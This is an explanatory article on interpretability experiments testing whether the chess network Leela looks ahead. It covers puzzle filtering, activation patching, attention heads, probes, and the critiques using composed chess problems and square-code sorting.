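Jenner and colleagues claim only that puzzles the weak network cannot solve are more likely to require look-ahead. They explicitly do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They use the filter to find promising positions and rely on experiments on Leela's activations for evidence of look-ahead.

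A calculation with invented numbers shows how modest this claim is. Suppose that Leela uses look-ahead in 10% of the original puzzles, and that 7% of those pass the filter, compared with 2% of the rest. Then:

- 90,000 puzzles involve look-ahead, and 6,300 of them pass.
- 810,000 puzzles do not, and 16,200 of them pass.

The total is 22,500, the size of the actual set. The share of puzzles with look-ahead has risen from 10% to 28%, so the claim is true, and yet Leela solves nearly three-quarters of the filtered puzzles in some other way. In general,

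odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (pass rate with look-ahead / pass rate without it).

The filter helps only if the ratio in brackets is greater than 1. In the example, it is 3.5. The objection about stored patterns implies that the ratio could be much closer to 1, because Little Demon 2 will also fail puzzles that need a rare piece of knowledge, and those puzzles will pass the filter too. If both kinds of puzzle passed at the same rate of 2.5%, the filtered set would again contain 22,500 puzzles, but only 10% of them would involve look-ahead, the same share as before filtering. The filtering procedure does not show what the true ratio is.

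Jenner's account of the experiments to Filan is consistent with a filtered set that mixes puzzles Leela solves by looking ahead with puzzles it solves by recognition. He said that the effects tend to be large where they appear, but that some of the filtered puzzles show essentially none. He and his colleagues examined some of these by hand and could often explain the absence of an effect, though he added that readers might not find the explanations convincing. Leela may have solved those puzzles by recognition, or it may have looked ahead but stored the information somewhere the experiments did not examine.

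The puzzles that the filter discarded are not evidence against look-ahead. Leela might represent the next few moves even in a simple fork that Little Demon 2 solves by recognizing the pattern alone. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that their set is unusually complex and that they cannot say how large a part look-ahead plays across all positions. Starting with hard puzzles was reasonable, but the share of puzzles that passed the filter doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

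A better-matched weak network would provide stronger evidence that the filtered puzzles require calculation. Researchers could train a transformer with about as many parameters as Leela but only three or four layers. It could store a comparable amount of chess knowledge but would have fewer steps to work out one move from another. If it failed puzzles that Leela solved, those failures would be harder to attribute to missing patterns. This would remove the difference in architecture and most of the difference in size, but the comparison would still be imperfect because some patterns may take many layers to recognize.

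## Altering one piece to test for look-ahead

Activation patching needs a corrupted position to go with each puzzle, and the choice of that position determines what the experiment can detect.

Jenner and colleagues first used another random puzzle from their dataset as the corrupted position. Because two unrelated puzzles differ almost everywhere, many parts of the network seemed important, and the results did little to locate the interesting ones. The results were much more useful when the researchers made small changes to positions by hand that altered the best move for a non-obvious reason. They wrote a program to generate such a corrupted position for every puzzle, using Little Demon 2, the weak network from the puzzle filter, to determine which changes are obvious.

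### Making the corrupted position

The program starts by generating every position that differs from the puzzle by one of these changes:

- adding a pawn of either colour on an empty square
- removing a pawn
- moving any other piece to any empty square, even one that it could not legally reach.

It discards illegal positions, such as those where the side not to move is in check. A few hundred candidates usually remain. Jenner and colleagues left out other changes, such as adding a knight or moving a pawn, because the three changes used almost always produced a suitable position and adding more would have made the number of candidates hard to manage.

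The program then chooses among the candidates as follows:

1. Keep a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original winning move falls below 10%.
2. Discard it if the weak network's log odds for that move fall by more than 0.2.
3. Discard it if the position becomes much better for the side to move. The measure is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, according to Leela's value head, and the limit is a rise of 0.1.
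4. From the candidates that remain, pick the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities least.

The first rule ensures that there is an effect to trace. Leela gives the winning move a probability of at least 50% in every filtered puzzle, so the move's log odds start at 0 or higher. In the altered position, the probability is below 10%, which puts the log odds below −2.2. The alteration therefore lowers the move's log odds by more than 2.2, and patching shows which squares carry the information responsible for the drop.

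The second rule removes changes that spoil the winning move for an obvious reason, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the target square. The probability that the weak network, Little Demon 2, gives the move may change only slightly. If the network gave the move 3% in the puzzle, it must still give the move about 2.5% in the corrupted position.

The third rule removes changes that make some other move extremely good, for example by putting the opponent's queen where it can be captured. The original move would then drop in Leela's ranking without having become any worse. The rule cannot catch every such case, because the difference between the two probabilities is never more than 1, so no candidate can exceed the limit if the difference is already above 0.9. The last step helps with these cases, because a queen that White can take for nothing would probably change the weak network's move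 probabilities a great deal.

The last step measures the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P(m) and Q(m) be the weak network's probabilities for a move m in the puzzle and in the candidate position, and let M(m) be the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(m) log(P(m)/M(m)) + ½ Σ Q(m) log(Q(m)/M(m)),

where each sum runs over all moves and a move with zero probability adds nothing. With natural logarithms, the result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 if they have no move in common. It remains finite when a move is possible in only one of the positions, which is useful here because adding or moving a piece often changes the list of legal moves.

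For example, suppose the weak network gives three moves probabilities of 3%, 60% and 37% in the puzzle. A candidate position with 3%, 55% and 42% has a divergence of about 0.001, and one with 3%, 20% and 77% has a divergence of about 0.09. Both pass the second rule because they leave the winning move at 3%, but the program would choose the first.

In the running example, an extra pawn on h6 would block the rook's check. White can still sacrifice the knight and Black still has to capture it, so a small network that evaluates the sacrifice mainly by what can capture the knight should give the move about the same probability as before.

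Other alterations would fail for different reasons. Removing a pawn far from the king would probably leave the sacrifice winning, so Leela's probability for it would stay high. Moving the white knight to a square from which it cannot reach g6 would make the sacrifice impossible, so both Leela's and the weak network's probabilities for it would drop to zero.

Jenner and colleagues designed these rules by hand to give changes they considered interesting, and they call the exact cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. As with the puzzle filter, they did not adjust them to improve the experimental results.

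Before Jenner and colleagues retrained Leela to work without the preceding positions, they tried filling in the missing history with zeros, copies of the current position and invented positions. Leela's output usually stayed about the same, but sometimes it changed a lot for reasons they could not identify. Some patching effects in the original network might therefore have come from the artificial history instead of the changed piece.

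### Patching one square at a time

If Leela represents future moves, it could store them anywhere in its activations. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would store them on the squares involved in each move, because the policy head computes a move's score from the squares where the piece starts and lands.

They tested this by patching one square in one layer at a time. In the running example, the most important square is h6 in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers.

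The network's architecture explains the effects on h6 and g6. The two inputs differ only on h6, so every later difference must start there, and the policy head computes the knight move's score partly from g6. The architecture gives h4 no special role, but the square matters in this puzzle because the rook will give mate there two moves later.

The same sequence appears in the averages over the whole dataset. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88. Jenner and colleagues also took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the changed square and the target squares of the first and third moves. These largest effects average 0.55. The comparison is demanding because they picked the most important of the 61 squares after measuring the effects, while the recorded line fixed the third move's square in advance.

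The result depends on how the program chooses corrupted positions. A suitable change has to ruin the winning line while barely affecting the weak network. This favours changes that matter only at a later move, like the pawn on h6, so the difference between the two positions will often concern the third move, which directs the experiment towards that move's square. But this selection cannot create the effect in a network that ignores h4 when choosing the knight move.

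A detailed learned pattern that includes the state of h4 could still produce the same result. Jenner told Filan that he and his colleagues could think of no explanation other than look-ahead for effects this large and specific. He also said that these experiments need more interpretation than a direct prediction of future moves, and that it is hard to rule out other explanations.

Patching from the corrupted position into the puzzle shows that the replaced information was necessary. The explainer *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024) describes how patching in the opposite direction would test whether it is sufficient. In the running example, this test would run Leela on the position with the changed h6, insert the original activation on h4, and check whether Leela chose the sacrifice again. Jenner and colleagues report patching only in the first direction.

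They repeated their experiments with the value head, measuring the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the correct move, and found much the same pattern. The two heads share almost all of the network, so this evidence is not fully independent.

### An attention head that links the third move to the first

Information stored at h4 can affect the score of the knight move only if attention heads carry it to g6 or the knight's starting square. Each head has a 64 × 64 table of numbers that sets how much information each square takes in from every square.

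Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 heads, one at a time. One of them, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest number in its table is the entry that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the running example, that entry links h4 to g6.

They then set this one entry, out of about 1.5 million such entries in Leela, to zero, which requires no corrupted position. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries in the table to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

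Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. This agrees with the patching results, in which the third move's square is important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square matters most after layer 12.

However, L12H12 is only part of the explanation. The fall exceeds 1.5 in somewhat over 10% of puzzles, so the entry is less important in most of them. Jenner and colleagues expect that other heads also carry information from later moves to earlier ones.

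### Heads that follow the movement of the pieces

To decide whether a future rook move to h4 is good, a network has to work out what a rook on h4 would do. Jenner and colleagues looked for heads that might help with this and found many whose tables resemble the legal moves of one kind of piece. In a knight head, each square takes in information mainly from squares a knight's move away. They inspected the tables and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers.

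They left out the other pieces because few puzzles in the dataset begin with a king move, pawns move and capture in different ways, and Leela seems to handle queens mainly by combining rook and bishop heads.

The experiment stops information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that will land there. In the running example, it would block everything the rook heads carry out of h4 except through the connection between h4 and d4, the rook's starting square. That connection remains so that Leela can still represent the rook move itself. Without the others, the rook heads cannot pass on what a rook on h4 would attack, including the king.

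Jenner and colleagues ran this test only on puzzles whose recorded line is longer than three moves, because they wanted positions with something left to work out after the third move. This excluded the running example. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log odds of Leela's top move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

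This effect is more common than the effect of removing the single entry in L12H12, but the intervention is also much larger. Blocking one square in all 29 rook heads removes about 1,800 entries. The two tests use different puzzles too. This one excludes lines that end at the third move, which make up most of the filtered set, so the 60% applies to a minority of the dataset.

These heads are probably not used only for look-ahead. A rook head could also detect attacks by a rook already on the board, and Jenner and colleagues expect that the heads have many such simple uses. The comparison with other kinds of piece shows that the damage depends on which piece is due to arrive. If h4 were just an important square, blocking it in the bishop heads should have done more harm.

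### Predicting the third move

Patching and blocking show that information on the third move's square affects Leela's choice. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to test whether that information identifies the move. The probe has the same mathematical form as an attention head, an idea they took from L12H12.

The probe starts from the first move's target square, which Leela's own output supplies. It then gives every square y on the board a score for being the third move's target. Apart from a constant, the score is

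score(y) = (U a_y) · (V a_f),

where a_y is the activation on y and a_f is the activation on the first move's target square. U and V are learned matrices that each reduce an activation from 768 numbers to 32. The dot means multiplying the two short lists entry by entry and adding the results. The probe converts the 64 scores into probabilities and predicts the square with the highest. A second probe of the same form starts from the predicted target and looks for the square that the piece comes from.

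Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rises through the network and peaks at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The abstract describes the 92% as accuracy in predicting the move, but the detailed results report it as accuracy in predicting the target square. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports 90% from a rerun on 23,601 puzzles selected with the same criteria.

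This result depends on the forced reply more than the other results do. Suppose Black could answer the knight's check in two equally good ways, one allowing a rook mate on h4 and the other a queen mate on g7. The Lichess record would contain only one of these lines, so even a perfect account of Leela's plans would match it at most about half the time. The filter removes most such puzzles, along with every puzzle that Leela gets wrong. The 92% is therefore the accuracy when there is only one future move to predict and Leela has found the line that leads to it. Accuracy in ordinary positions would almost certainly be lower.

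The random network control shows that the probe cannot easily work out the third move from the placement of the pieces alone. But a random network has had no chess training, so the gap between 15% and 92% reflects everything Leela has learned, including things that could help the probe without being about the future. For example, if Leela marks h4 as a good square for a rook near an exposed king, the probe might pick h4 for that reason. Training the same probe on a decent chess network that is unlikely to look ahead would be a stricter test.

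The patching and blocking experiments provide the evidence that the information detected by the probe affects Leela's choice of move. The probe alone doesn't show this. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harms Leela's play, but that other changes of similar size do about as much harm. He and his colleagues also had no result in which adding a direction made Leela choose a different move.

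### When the first two moves land on different squares

Jenner and colleagues generally found much stronger effects in the 83% of filtered puzzles where the first two moves land on the same square than in the remaining 17%.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for the average of 1.88. The same-square group would have to average about 2.27 if the effect in the different-square group were zero, or 1.88 if the two groups were equal. Before filtering, only 47% of the puzzles were in the same-square group. With that mixture and the same effect within each group, the overall average would be between 1.06 and 1.88. Both figures are well above 0.55, the largest effect among other squares, although that figure could also change with the mixture.

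Most of the results follow the same pattern in each group and differ only in size, but L12H12 is an exception. When the first two moves land on different squares, removing the single entry that links the third move to the first does less damage than removing the other 4,095. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may be doing something else in these puzzles, and that this other role seems less important. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* also reports that L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square. The description of L12H12 as a link from a future move to the present one therefore applies mainly to sacrifices and exchanges, which the filter had made unusually common.

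### Why the opponent's square shows little effect

If Leela follows the line move by move, the square of the opponent's reply should matter too. The running example can't show whether it does, because the knight move and the capture both land on g6. In the different-square puzzles, which can, the second move's square does not stand out. Jenner and colleagues also blocked the route in L12H12 from the third move's square to the second's, which did even less damage than blocking the route to the first's.

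The paper gives two possible reasons. First, the reply is usually obvious in this dataset, so Leela may not need much computation to represent it. Second, if Leela overlooked Black's best reply, the sacrifice would look at least as attractive as before, so the probability of the correct move would not fall.

A third possible reason for the small effect is the way the program makes corrupted positions. Patching can detect only information that differs between the two positions. With a pawn on h6, Black still has to capture on g6, but the rook's move afterwards changes. If the reply is the same in both positions, Leela's representation of it may also be nearly the same, so swapping one copy for the other would have little effect. The small effect therefore does not show that Leela ignores the reply. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* reports that probes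 find information about the opponent's moves in Leela's activations.

A better test would use changes that affect the reply itself, such as one that gives Black a second way to answer the check. Such positions are hard to produce in bulk. Jenner and colleagues noticed a head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but they did not include it in their paper. More generally, they found that studying some mechanisms required positions or changes with very specific properties, and they could make a few of these by hand but not easily generate them by program.

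### How Leela looks ahead, and how often

The experiments are compatible with very different methods of choosing a move, two of which Jenner described to Filan. Leela might identify a rook mate on h4 as a good outcome and search for a move that makes it possible. Or it might start with the knight sacrifice, work out the best continuation and use that to evaluate the sacrifice. Either method could produce the observed effects, because both need information about h4 when choosing the knight move.

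Because every puzzle in the set has one winning line, the experiments also do not test whether Leela compares lines. Jenner and his colleagues briefly tried a few positions where either of two first moves led to a similar checkmate. The value head still showed a win when they interfered with one of the moves, but interfering with both lowered the evaluation by more than the sum of the separate effects, as one would expect if Leela's evaluation reflected that either move was enough. They did not publish the test, because they had no easy way to find enough suitable puzzles to check the result across a large set.

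The filtered puzzles are also too unusual to show how common look-ahead is. In the first version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues fairly called their findings an "existence proof", since they are evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. They had the impression that the mechanisms were much less common in random positions, but did not measure this systematically.

Jenner told Filan he guesses that the network always does some look-ahead, but that this often has little influence because simpler rules have already produced the right move. This would be hard to test with the present method, because an ordinary position has no recorded line showing which future square to patch.

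## Composed chess problems as a harder test

Patching and probing show that Leela uses information about a future move's square, but not how it obtained that information. It might work through moves and replies with a general procedure, or it might have learned patterns detailed enough to include the later moves. In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the discussion website LessWrong, the pseudonymous p.b. (2024) argued that Leela relies mostly on learned patterns. To test this, p.b. gave Leela problems invented by composers, where patterns from ordinary games should be less useful.

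### Patterns that cover several moves

p.b. first made the argument in the discussion under Jenner and colleagues' announcement of their results, using the running example. During training, a network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop guards g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At first it would sometimes sacrifice the knight when the combination fails, but with more training it would learn the exceptions. For example, a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, and a black knight on g2 guards h4. The network would learn to avoid the sacrifice when either piece is there.

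p.b. calls the result a multi-move pattern. Because it depends on whether the rook can safely give check from h4, overwriting the activation on h4 would impair the network's choice, just as it did in the patching experiments. People can use such patterns too. p.b. would play the knight sacrifice instantly in a fast game, after checking the conditions of the pattern but without calculating.

On this view, the difference between a pattern and look-ahead appears only in unfamiliar cases. Suppose no training position had contained a piece that could block the rook's mate. A network relying on patterns might still detect that a bishop on d2 can reach h6, but it would have had no chance to learn that this spoils the knight sacrifice. A network that followed the line would reach the position after the rook's check, find the block and reject the sacrifice.

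Jenner replied that he saw a continuous range between the two. A network could learn the sacrifice for exactly these squares, or it could use the same mechanism for the mirror image, with the king on a8. It could also learn the more general rule that the pawn on h7 does not really protect g6, because capturing there opens the h-file. That rule would help it judge captures on g6 by other pieces. Increasingly general rules of this kind eventually amount to an algorithm. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle.

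p.b. also claimed that the 2024 experiments could not distinguish the two explanations even in principle, since any network that gets these positions right must have the relevant information somewhere. That goes a little too far. Jenner pointed to the attention heads, which seem to do the same job in a wide range of positions, and a collection of unrelated memorized patterns would not be expected to share them. But shared components do not settle the question either. A head that tracks rook moves would also help a network check whether the conditions of a memorized pattern hold.

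### Using the value head as a test

p.b. proposed a thought experiment to separate the explanations. Train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate. Then remove one tactical idea from the examples for predicting mates, but leave it in the examples for choosing moves. The network would still know which moves to play. If it could look ahead, it could follow those moves to the end and recognize the mate. If it relied on patterns, it would never have learned that this one leads to mate.

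Jenner doubted that the result would be so clear. He expected a narrow idea to carry over from one prediction to the other if both come from simple heads on top of a shared network. He was less sure about a broad idea, such as all back-rank mates.

Leela's existing policy and value heads allow a simpler test without retraining. p.b. reasoned that if Leela chooses the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, the value head should give a win probability close to 100%. If Leela chooses the move only because it looks promising, the probability could be moderate or low.

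*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains that the policy head learns from how often the external search examined each move, while the value head learns from the final result of the game. The players in those games used the external search, which would usually find a short forced mate. Positions with such a mate should therefore nearly always have led to a win, and a value head that recognized the mate would have learned to predict that win.

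The test is also directly relevant to the published claim. The final version of Jenner and colleagues' paper reports look-ahead in "the policy and value network" of Leela, whereas the first version mentioned only the policy network.

### How composed problems differ from puzzles

A composed problem comes with a task, such as "White to move and mate in two against any defence". By convention, the position must be reachable by legal moves from the start of a game, but most composed positions are very unlikely to occur in play. *The Digital Synaptic Neural Substrate* (2015), which deals with computer creativity, points out that a forced mate from a tournament game may look like a composed problem but lacks a composer's forethought.

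Composers try to make the first move hard to guess. They regard checks, captures and moves that restrict the black king as poor first moves, and value moves that would look weak in an ordinary game. Examining checks first quickly solves the running example but would often mislead a player in a composed problem.

In a prize-winning mate in two by the nineteenth-century composer Thomas Taverner, White begins by moving a rook to h1. White would have no immediate mate if Black could pass, but each of Black's 19 legal replies allows one. To confirm the solution, a solver has to consider the rook move, the 19 replies and a mate after each reply, or 39 moves in all. The solution to the running example, also a mate in two, has only three moves.

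p.b. expected these differences to expose a reliance on patterns. A general procedure for looking ahead should still work when the pieces stand in odd places, because the rules of chess are the same. Patterns learned from ordinary games should transfer less well.

### The Schwalbe dataset

p.b. collected the problems from the website of the Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. The source was probably Schwalbe's *Chess Problem Database Server*, which volunteers develop and maintain. Most of the collection was unsuitable.

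| Stage | Problems left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the website | 193,704 | 100% |
| Normal rules, solution checked with Stockfish | 54,424 | 28.1% |
| Only one winning move | 1,895 | 1.0% |
| Only one winning move, and a mate in fewer than ten | 1,274 | 0.7% |

p.b. removed the many problems that belong to fairy chess, which uses invented rules or pieces. White moves first and wins in all the problems that passed the Stockfish check.

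In many composed mates, White is so far ahead that several moves win, and the challenge is to find the fastest win. Leela's training rewards winning, whether quickly or slowly, so choosing a slower win would not be a mistake. Requiring a single winning move excludes these problems. In the 1,895 that remain, every first move except the solution fails to win.

This rule removes more than 96% of the validated problems, so the final set is not representative of chess composition. It excludes problems in which White could win slowly by ordinary means, so White should be in some difficulty in an unusually large share of the remaining positions. Like Lichess puzzles, the remaining problems have one good first move. Unlike Jenner and colleagues, however, p.b. did not require Black's replies to be obvious.

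### What Leela got right and how confident it was

Leela's top choice was the correct first move in a little over half of the 1,895 problems. Since a typical position has about 30 legal moves, random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. The score counts only the first move, so it doesn't show whether Leela would have played the rest of the solution correctly.

p.b. then looked at how the results varied with the length of the mate. People and search programs find longer mates harder, and a network that relied heavily on calculation should too. Leela generally solved the longer mates more often.

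The value head's win probability was around 40% for the mates Leela solved, regardless of their length, and around 30% for the mates it failed to solve. The two distributions also looked similar, with no sign that the win probability rose much when Leela chose the winning move.

The number and value of the pieces on each side made a much larger difference. Even among the problems that Leela solved, the average win probability fell to zero when White was far enough behind in material. In those positions Leela chose a move that wins by force, but its value head predicted that White would not win. A player who had calculated the mate would expect White to win despite the missing pieces.

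p.b. concluded that Leela recognizes several tactical ideas that might combine into a successful attack, without working out whether they do. That would explain a moderate win probability in a position that is completely winning.

The results for mates in two are the most relevant to Jenner and colleagues' findings. A mate in seven takes 13 moves, counting both sides, and nobody had claimed that Leela represents a line that long. Leela could look ahead three moves and still fail to recognize such a mate. But a mate in two takes only three moves, and p.b. reports no higher confidence for the short mates that Leela solved.

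Even so, an average of 40% leaves room for some calculation. Suppose that Leela sees the mate in a share s of the solved problems and gives a win probability of 100% there, and that in the rest it gives 30%, as it does for unsolved mates. Then

0.40 = 1.00 × s + 0.30 × (1 − s),

which gives s = 1/7, or about 14%. The assumption behind this figure is crude, because solved and unsolved problems may differ in other ways, such as material. If the solved ones were easier to evaluate for ordinary reasons, the true share would be lower. Without any assumption about the other problems, at most 44% of the solved ones could have a win probability of 90% or more, since a larger share would push the average above 40%.

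p.b. acknowledged that the results were compatible with a mixture in which pattern recognition does most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps. But p.b. still thought they ruled out deliberate calculation as the source of a substantial part of Leela's skill at solving puzzles or predicting results.

### Natural first moves

Jenner agreed that Leela probably did not understand many of these positions. He suggested that the problems were so hard that Leela often got the first move right partly by luck, because the move looked natural for reasons unrelated to the mate. If so, there is no reason to expect the value head to predict a win. He and his colleagues had used their weak-network filter to remove such cases.

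His explanation led to four predictions:

- The 2024 patching and blocking experiments would show smaller effects on the composed problems.
- Little Demon 2 would give the correct first moves a substantial probability.
- Leela would be much less confident in its moves than on the filtered Lichess puzzles.
- Leela would often get later moves wrong even after finding the first one.

Jenner offered to test the predictions if p.b. shared the dataset, but the discussion turned to what counts as search. The second prediction would be particularly easy to check, since it only requires running a very small network once on each problem. In the same reply, Jenner said that his own dataset included only puzzles where Little Demon 2 gave the correct move a probability below 5%. Cruz gives the same figure for the first move, while the paper gives 10%.

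p.b. had considered filtering the problems with a weaker network but expected an objection. If researchers choose positions that weak networks find hard and then show that Leela does badly on them, critics can say that the selection was adversarial, meaning that it was designed to produce failures. Leela might share the small network's weaknesses, and its score on those problems would then understate its general ability.

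The objection is reasonable for a study of how often Leela succeeds, but weaker for the value-head test, which can be limited to problems Leela solves. p.b. could remove every problem where Little Demon 2 gives the first move a probability above 10%, keep those where Leela gives it at least 50%, and check the win probabilities again. If they were still around 40%, luck would be a much less convincing explanation. If they rose towards 100%, the original result would mostly reflect moves that Leela had chosen without calculating why they worked.

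Jenner and p.b. disagreed less than the title of p.b.'s article suggests. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He objected to the claim that the results had ruled out a larger role for look-ahead, because the problems might be too hard to represent what Leela does well.

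p.b. explained that the article was deliberately about search and not just look-ahead. Its results are indeed better evidence against search. In a composed mate, White may need a different answer to each of many replies, and a network that can follow one forcing line could fail to recognize the win. Leela might therefore look ahead in the running example and still give a low win probability in a problem like Taverner's.

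### Other explanations for the results

The finding about longer mates has a simple alternative explanation, which p.b. also gives. The composer of a mate in two has only two white moves to make surprising, so the first is likely to be strange. In a longer problem, the surprise can come later and the first move can be more natural. Leela might then solve longer problems more often because their first moves are easier to guess, regardless of how much it calculates. Comparing short and long mates whose first moves get the same probability from Little Demon 2 would help separate the effect of a mate's length from the effect of an odd first move.

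The unfamiliarity of the positions is harder to deal with. p.b. chose them for that reason, but a network that looks ahead still relies on what it has learned to predict plausible moves and judge the position at the end of the line. If it predicts moves badly in strange positions, it may follow the wrong line, and the value head will miss the mate even though the network does look ahead.

Results from another network suggest that performance depends on the kind of unfamiliarity. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* describes a 270-million-parameter network whose training data excluded all positions with features that normally require a promoted pawn, such as a third white queen or two bishops of one side on same-coloured squares. On Lichess puzzles with these features, the network matched Stockfish's top move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary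 puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it made legal moves 90% of the time but matched Stockfish only 2% of the time.

Composed problems probably fall between these extremes. Composers avoid obviously promoted pieces, so the positions are strange mainly because of where the pieces stand. The small drop on unfamiliar puzzles suggests that a network can handle some novelty, but those positions came from real games and had ordinary tactical solutions. The result therefore doesn't show how much less accurate Leela's evaluations are on composed problems.

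The value head may also miss information that the policy head uses, because it first reduces each square's 768 numbers to 32, while the policy head works from the full activations. Information about a mate could therefore in principle affect the choice of move but not the win probability. This is unlikely to explain all of p.b.'s results, since Jenner and colleagues found similar patching effects in both heads. The value head can also respond to a winning move once it has been played. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that, in 97.0% of a set of puzzles that Leela answers wrongly, the value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after Leela's choice.

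p.b. mentioned having another set of puzzles, taken from Lichess games, and considered repeating the analysis on it. High win probabilities there and low ones on composed problems would suggest that unfamiliar positions were part of the difficulty, though they could also mean that Leela knows the patterns in ordinary games better.

A more direct test would pair each composed problem with a corrupted position, as in the patching experiments. Both positions would be equally strange, and moving a piece instead of removing one would keep the material the same. If the value head gave a 40% chance of winning in both positions, it would have missed the mate. If it gave 40% in the original and 10% in the altered position, it would have detected at least part of what makes the combination work, even though 40% is far from a certain win.

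## Sorting puzzles by squares, length and alternatives

Averaging over a whole puzzle set can hide large differences between kinds of puzzle. Jenner and colleagues split their puzzles into two groups and found stronger effects in those where the opponent captures on the first move's target square. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Cruz extended this split to every move in the line, and also collected longer lines and positions in which Leela rates two moves about equally.

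Every Lichess puzzle has themes, which describe tactics the way people explain them. Cruz instead sorted the puzzles only by the squares where the moves land. This suits Leela because its policy head computes a move's score partly from the target square, and because earlier experiments had found information about future moves mainly on target squares.

### The code

Each move in a line is coded with a digit for its target square. The first move gets 1. Each later move gets the next unused digit if it lands on a new square, or the square's existing digit if an earlier move landed there.

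In the running example, the knight lands on g6 (1), the pawn captures it on g6 (1) and the rook lands on h4 (2), so the code is 112. The prefix is M if the line contains checkmate and N if it doesn't, which puts the running example in M112. In one of Lichess's sample records, a bishop gives check on e6, the king moves to d8 and the queen mates on f8, so that puzzle is in M123.

Three-move lines have five possible codes, but 121 almost never occurs, because the solver's own piece is still standing on the first square. (It would take an en passant capture, the one kind of capture in which the captured pawn is not on the square where the capturing pawn lands.) These are the other four:

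| Code | What happens |
|---|---|
| 111 | The opponent captures the moved piece, and the solver recaptures |
| 112 | The opponent captures the moved piece, and the solver moves to another square |
| 122 | The opponent moves to another square, and the solver captures there |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares |

The code doesn't record which pieces move, which squares they start from, or whether a capture wins or loses material. If White trades knights on g6 and then moves a rook to h4, the line has the same code as the knight sacrifice. To check whether leaving out the starting squares mattered, Cruz split the 112 puzzles by how those squares relate to the other squares in the line. The patching results were about the same in each subset.

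There are 5 possible codes for three moves, 52 for five and 877 for seven, although the rules of chess exclude many of them. For lines with a single solution, Cruz reports only codes with about 50 or more puzzles.

### The three sets

Cruz used three sets of puzzles:

- The roughly 22,000 puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had filtered supplied the three-move and five-move lines.
- A new set of about 2,200 puzzles has lines exactly seven moves long. The seventh move has to land on a different square from the first, third and fifth, because patching a shared square would not show which move was responsible.
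- A third set has 609 puzzles in which Leela finds two different lines plausible.

The rules require Leela to give each of the first three moves in a seven-move line a probability of at least 50%, but they set no minimum for the later moves. Leela might therefore choose a different fifth or seventh move even after reaching that position. The recorded seventh move would then be the wrong one to look for.

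Cruz also separated lines by length. Jenner and colleagues had grouped a five-move line such as 11234 with the three-move 112 lines, while Cruz gave it its own group.

### What sorting showed in three-move lines

Cruz patched each of Leela's 360 attention heads in each group. L12H12, the head that Jenner and colleagues had linked to look-ahead, stands out only in group 112, where patching it lowers the log odds of the correct move by 0.73 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 33%. In group 111, two other heads, L11H10 and L11H13, matter more, but removing individual connections between squares in those heads had only small effects, so their role is unclear. In groups 122 and 123, no single head has a strong effect.

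The damage from patching the third move's target square also varies by group. It is greatest in 112, smaller in 123 and smallest in 122. In 111, the first and third moves have the same target square, so patching cannot separate their effects. The average of 1.88 that Jenner and colleagues reported therefore combines groups with much larger or smaller effects.

Leela may still look ahead in 122 and 123 even though no head stands out. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that overwriting one component can have little effect if another can do the same job. For instance, if two heads carry information to g6 about the rook's mate, patching either one leaves the other intact. Patching in the opposite direction, from the original position into the corrupted one, would be more likely to reveal both. Patching several heads at once would also help,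 but the number of combinations grows quickly.

Results also differ between mating and non-mating lines. In head L12H12, removing the connection from the third move's target square to the first's does more damage in mating puzzles (M112) than in non-mating ones (N112). L12H17, another head in the same layer, has little effect in three-move puzzles. In some five-move patterns, however, it also carries information from the third move's square to the first's, and its effect is larger when the line does not end in mate. Leela therefore seems to use partly different components depending on whether mate is near.

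The running example is a three-move mating sacrifice, the kind of puzzle in which the head L12H12 matters most. It illustrates that head well, but it isn't representative of how Leela handles a typical puzzle.

### The fifth and seventh moves

In five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's target square has a clear effect in some patterns and almost none in others. Cruz noticed that the difference depends on the three moves ending with the fifth. Coding just those three moves gives the familiar patterns again:

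| Full line | Last three moves, coded separately | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | 112 | Strong |
| 11234 | 123 | Moderate |
| 11233 | 122 | Very small |

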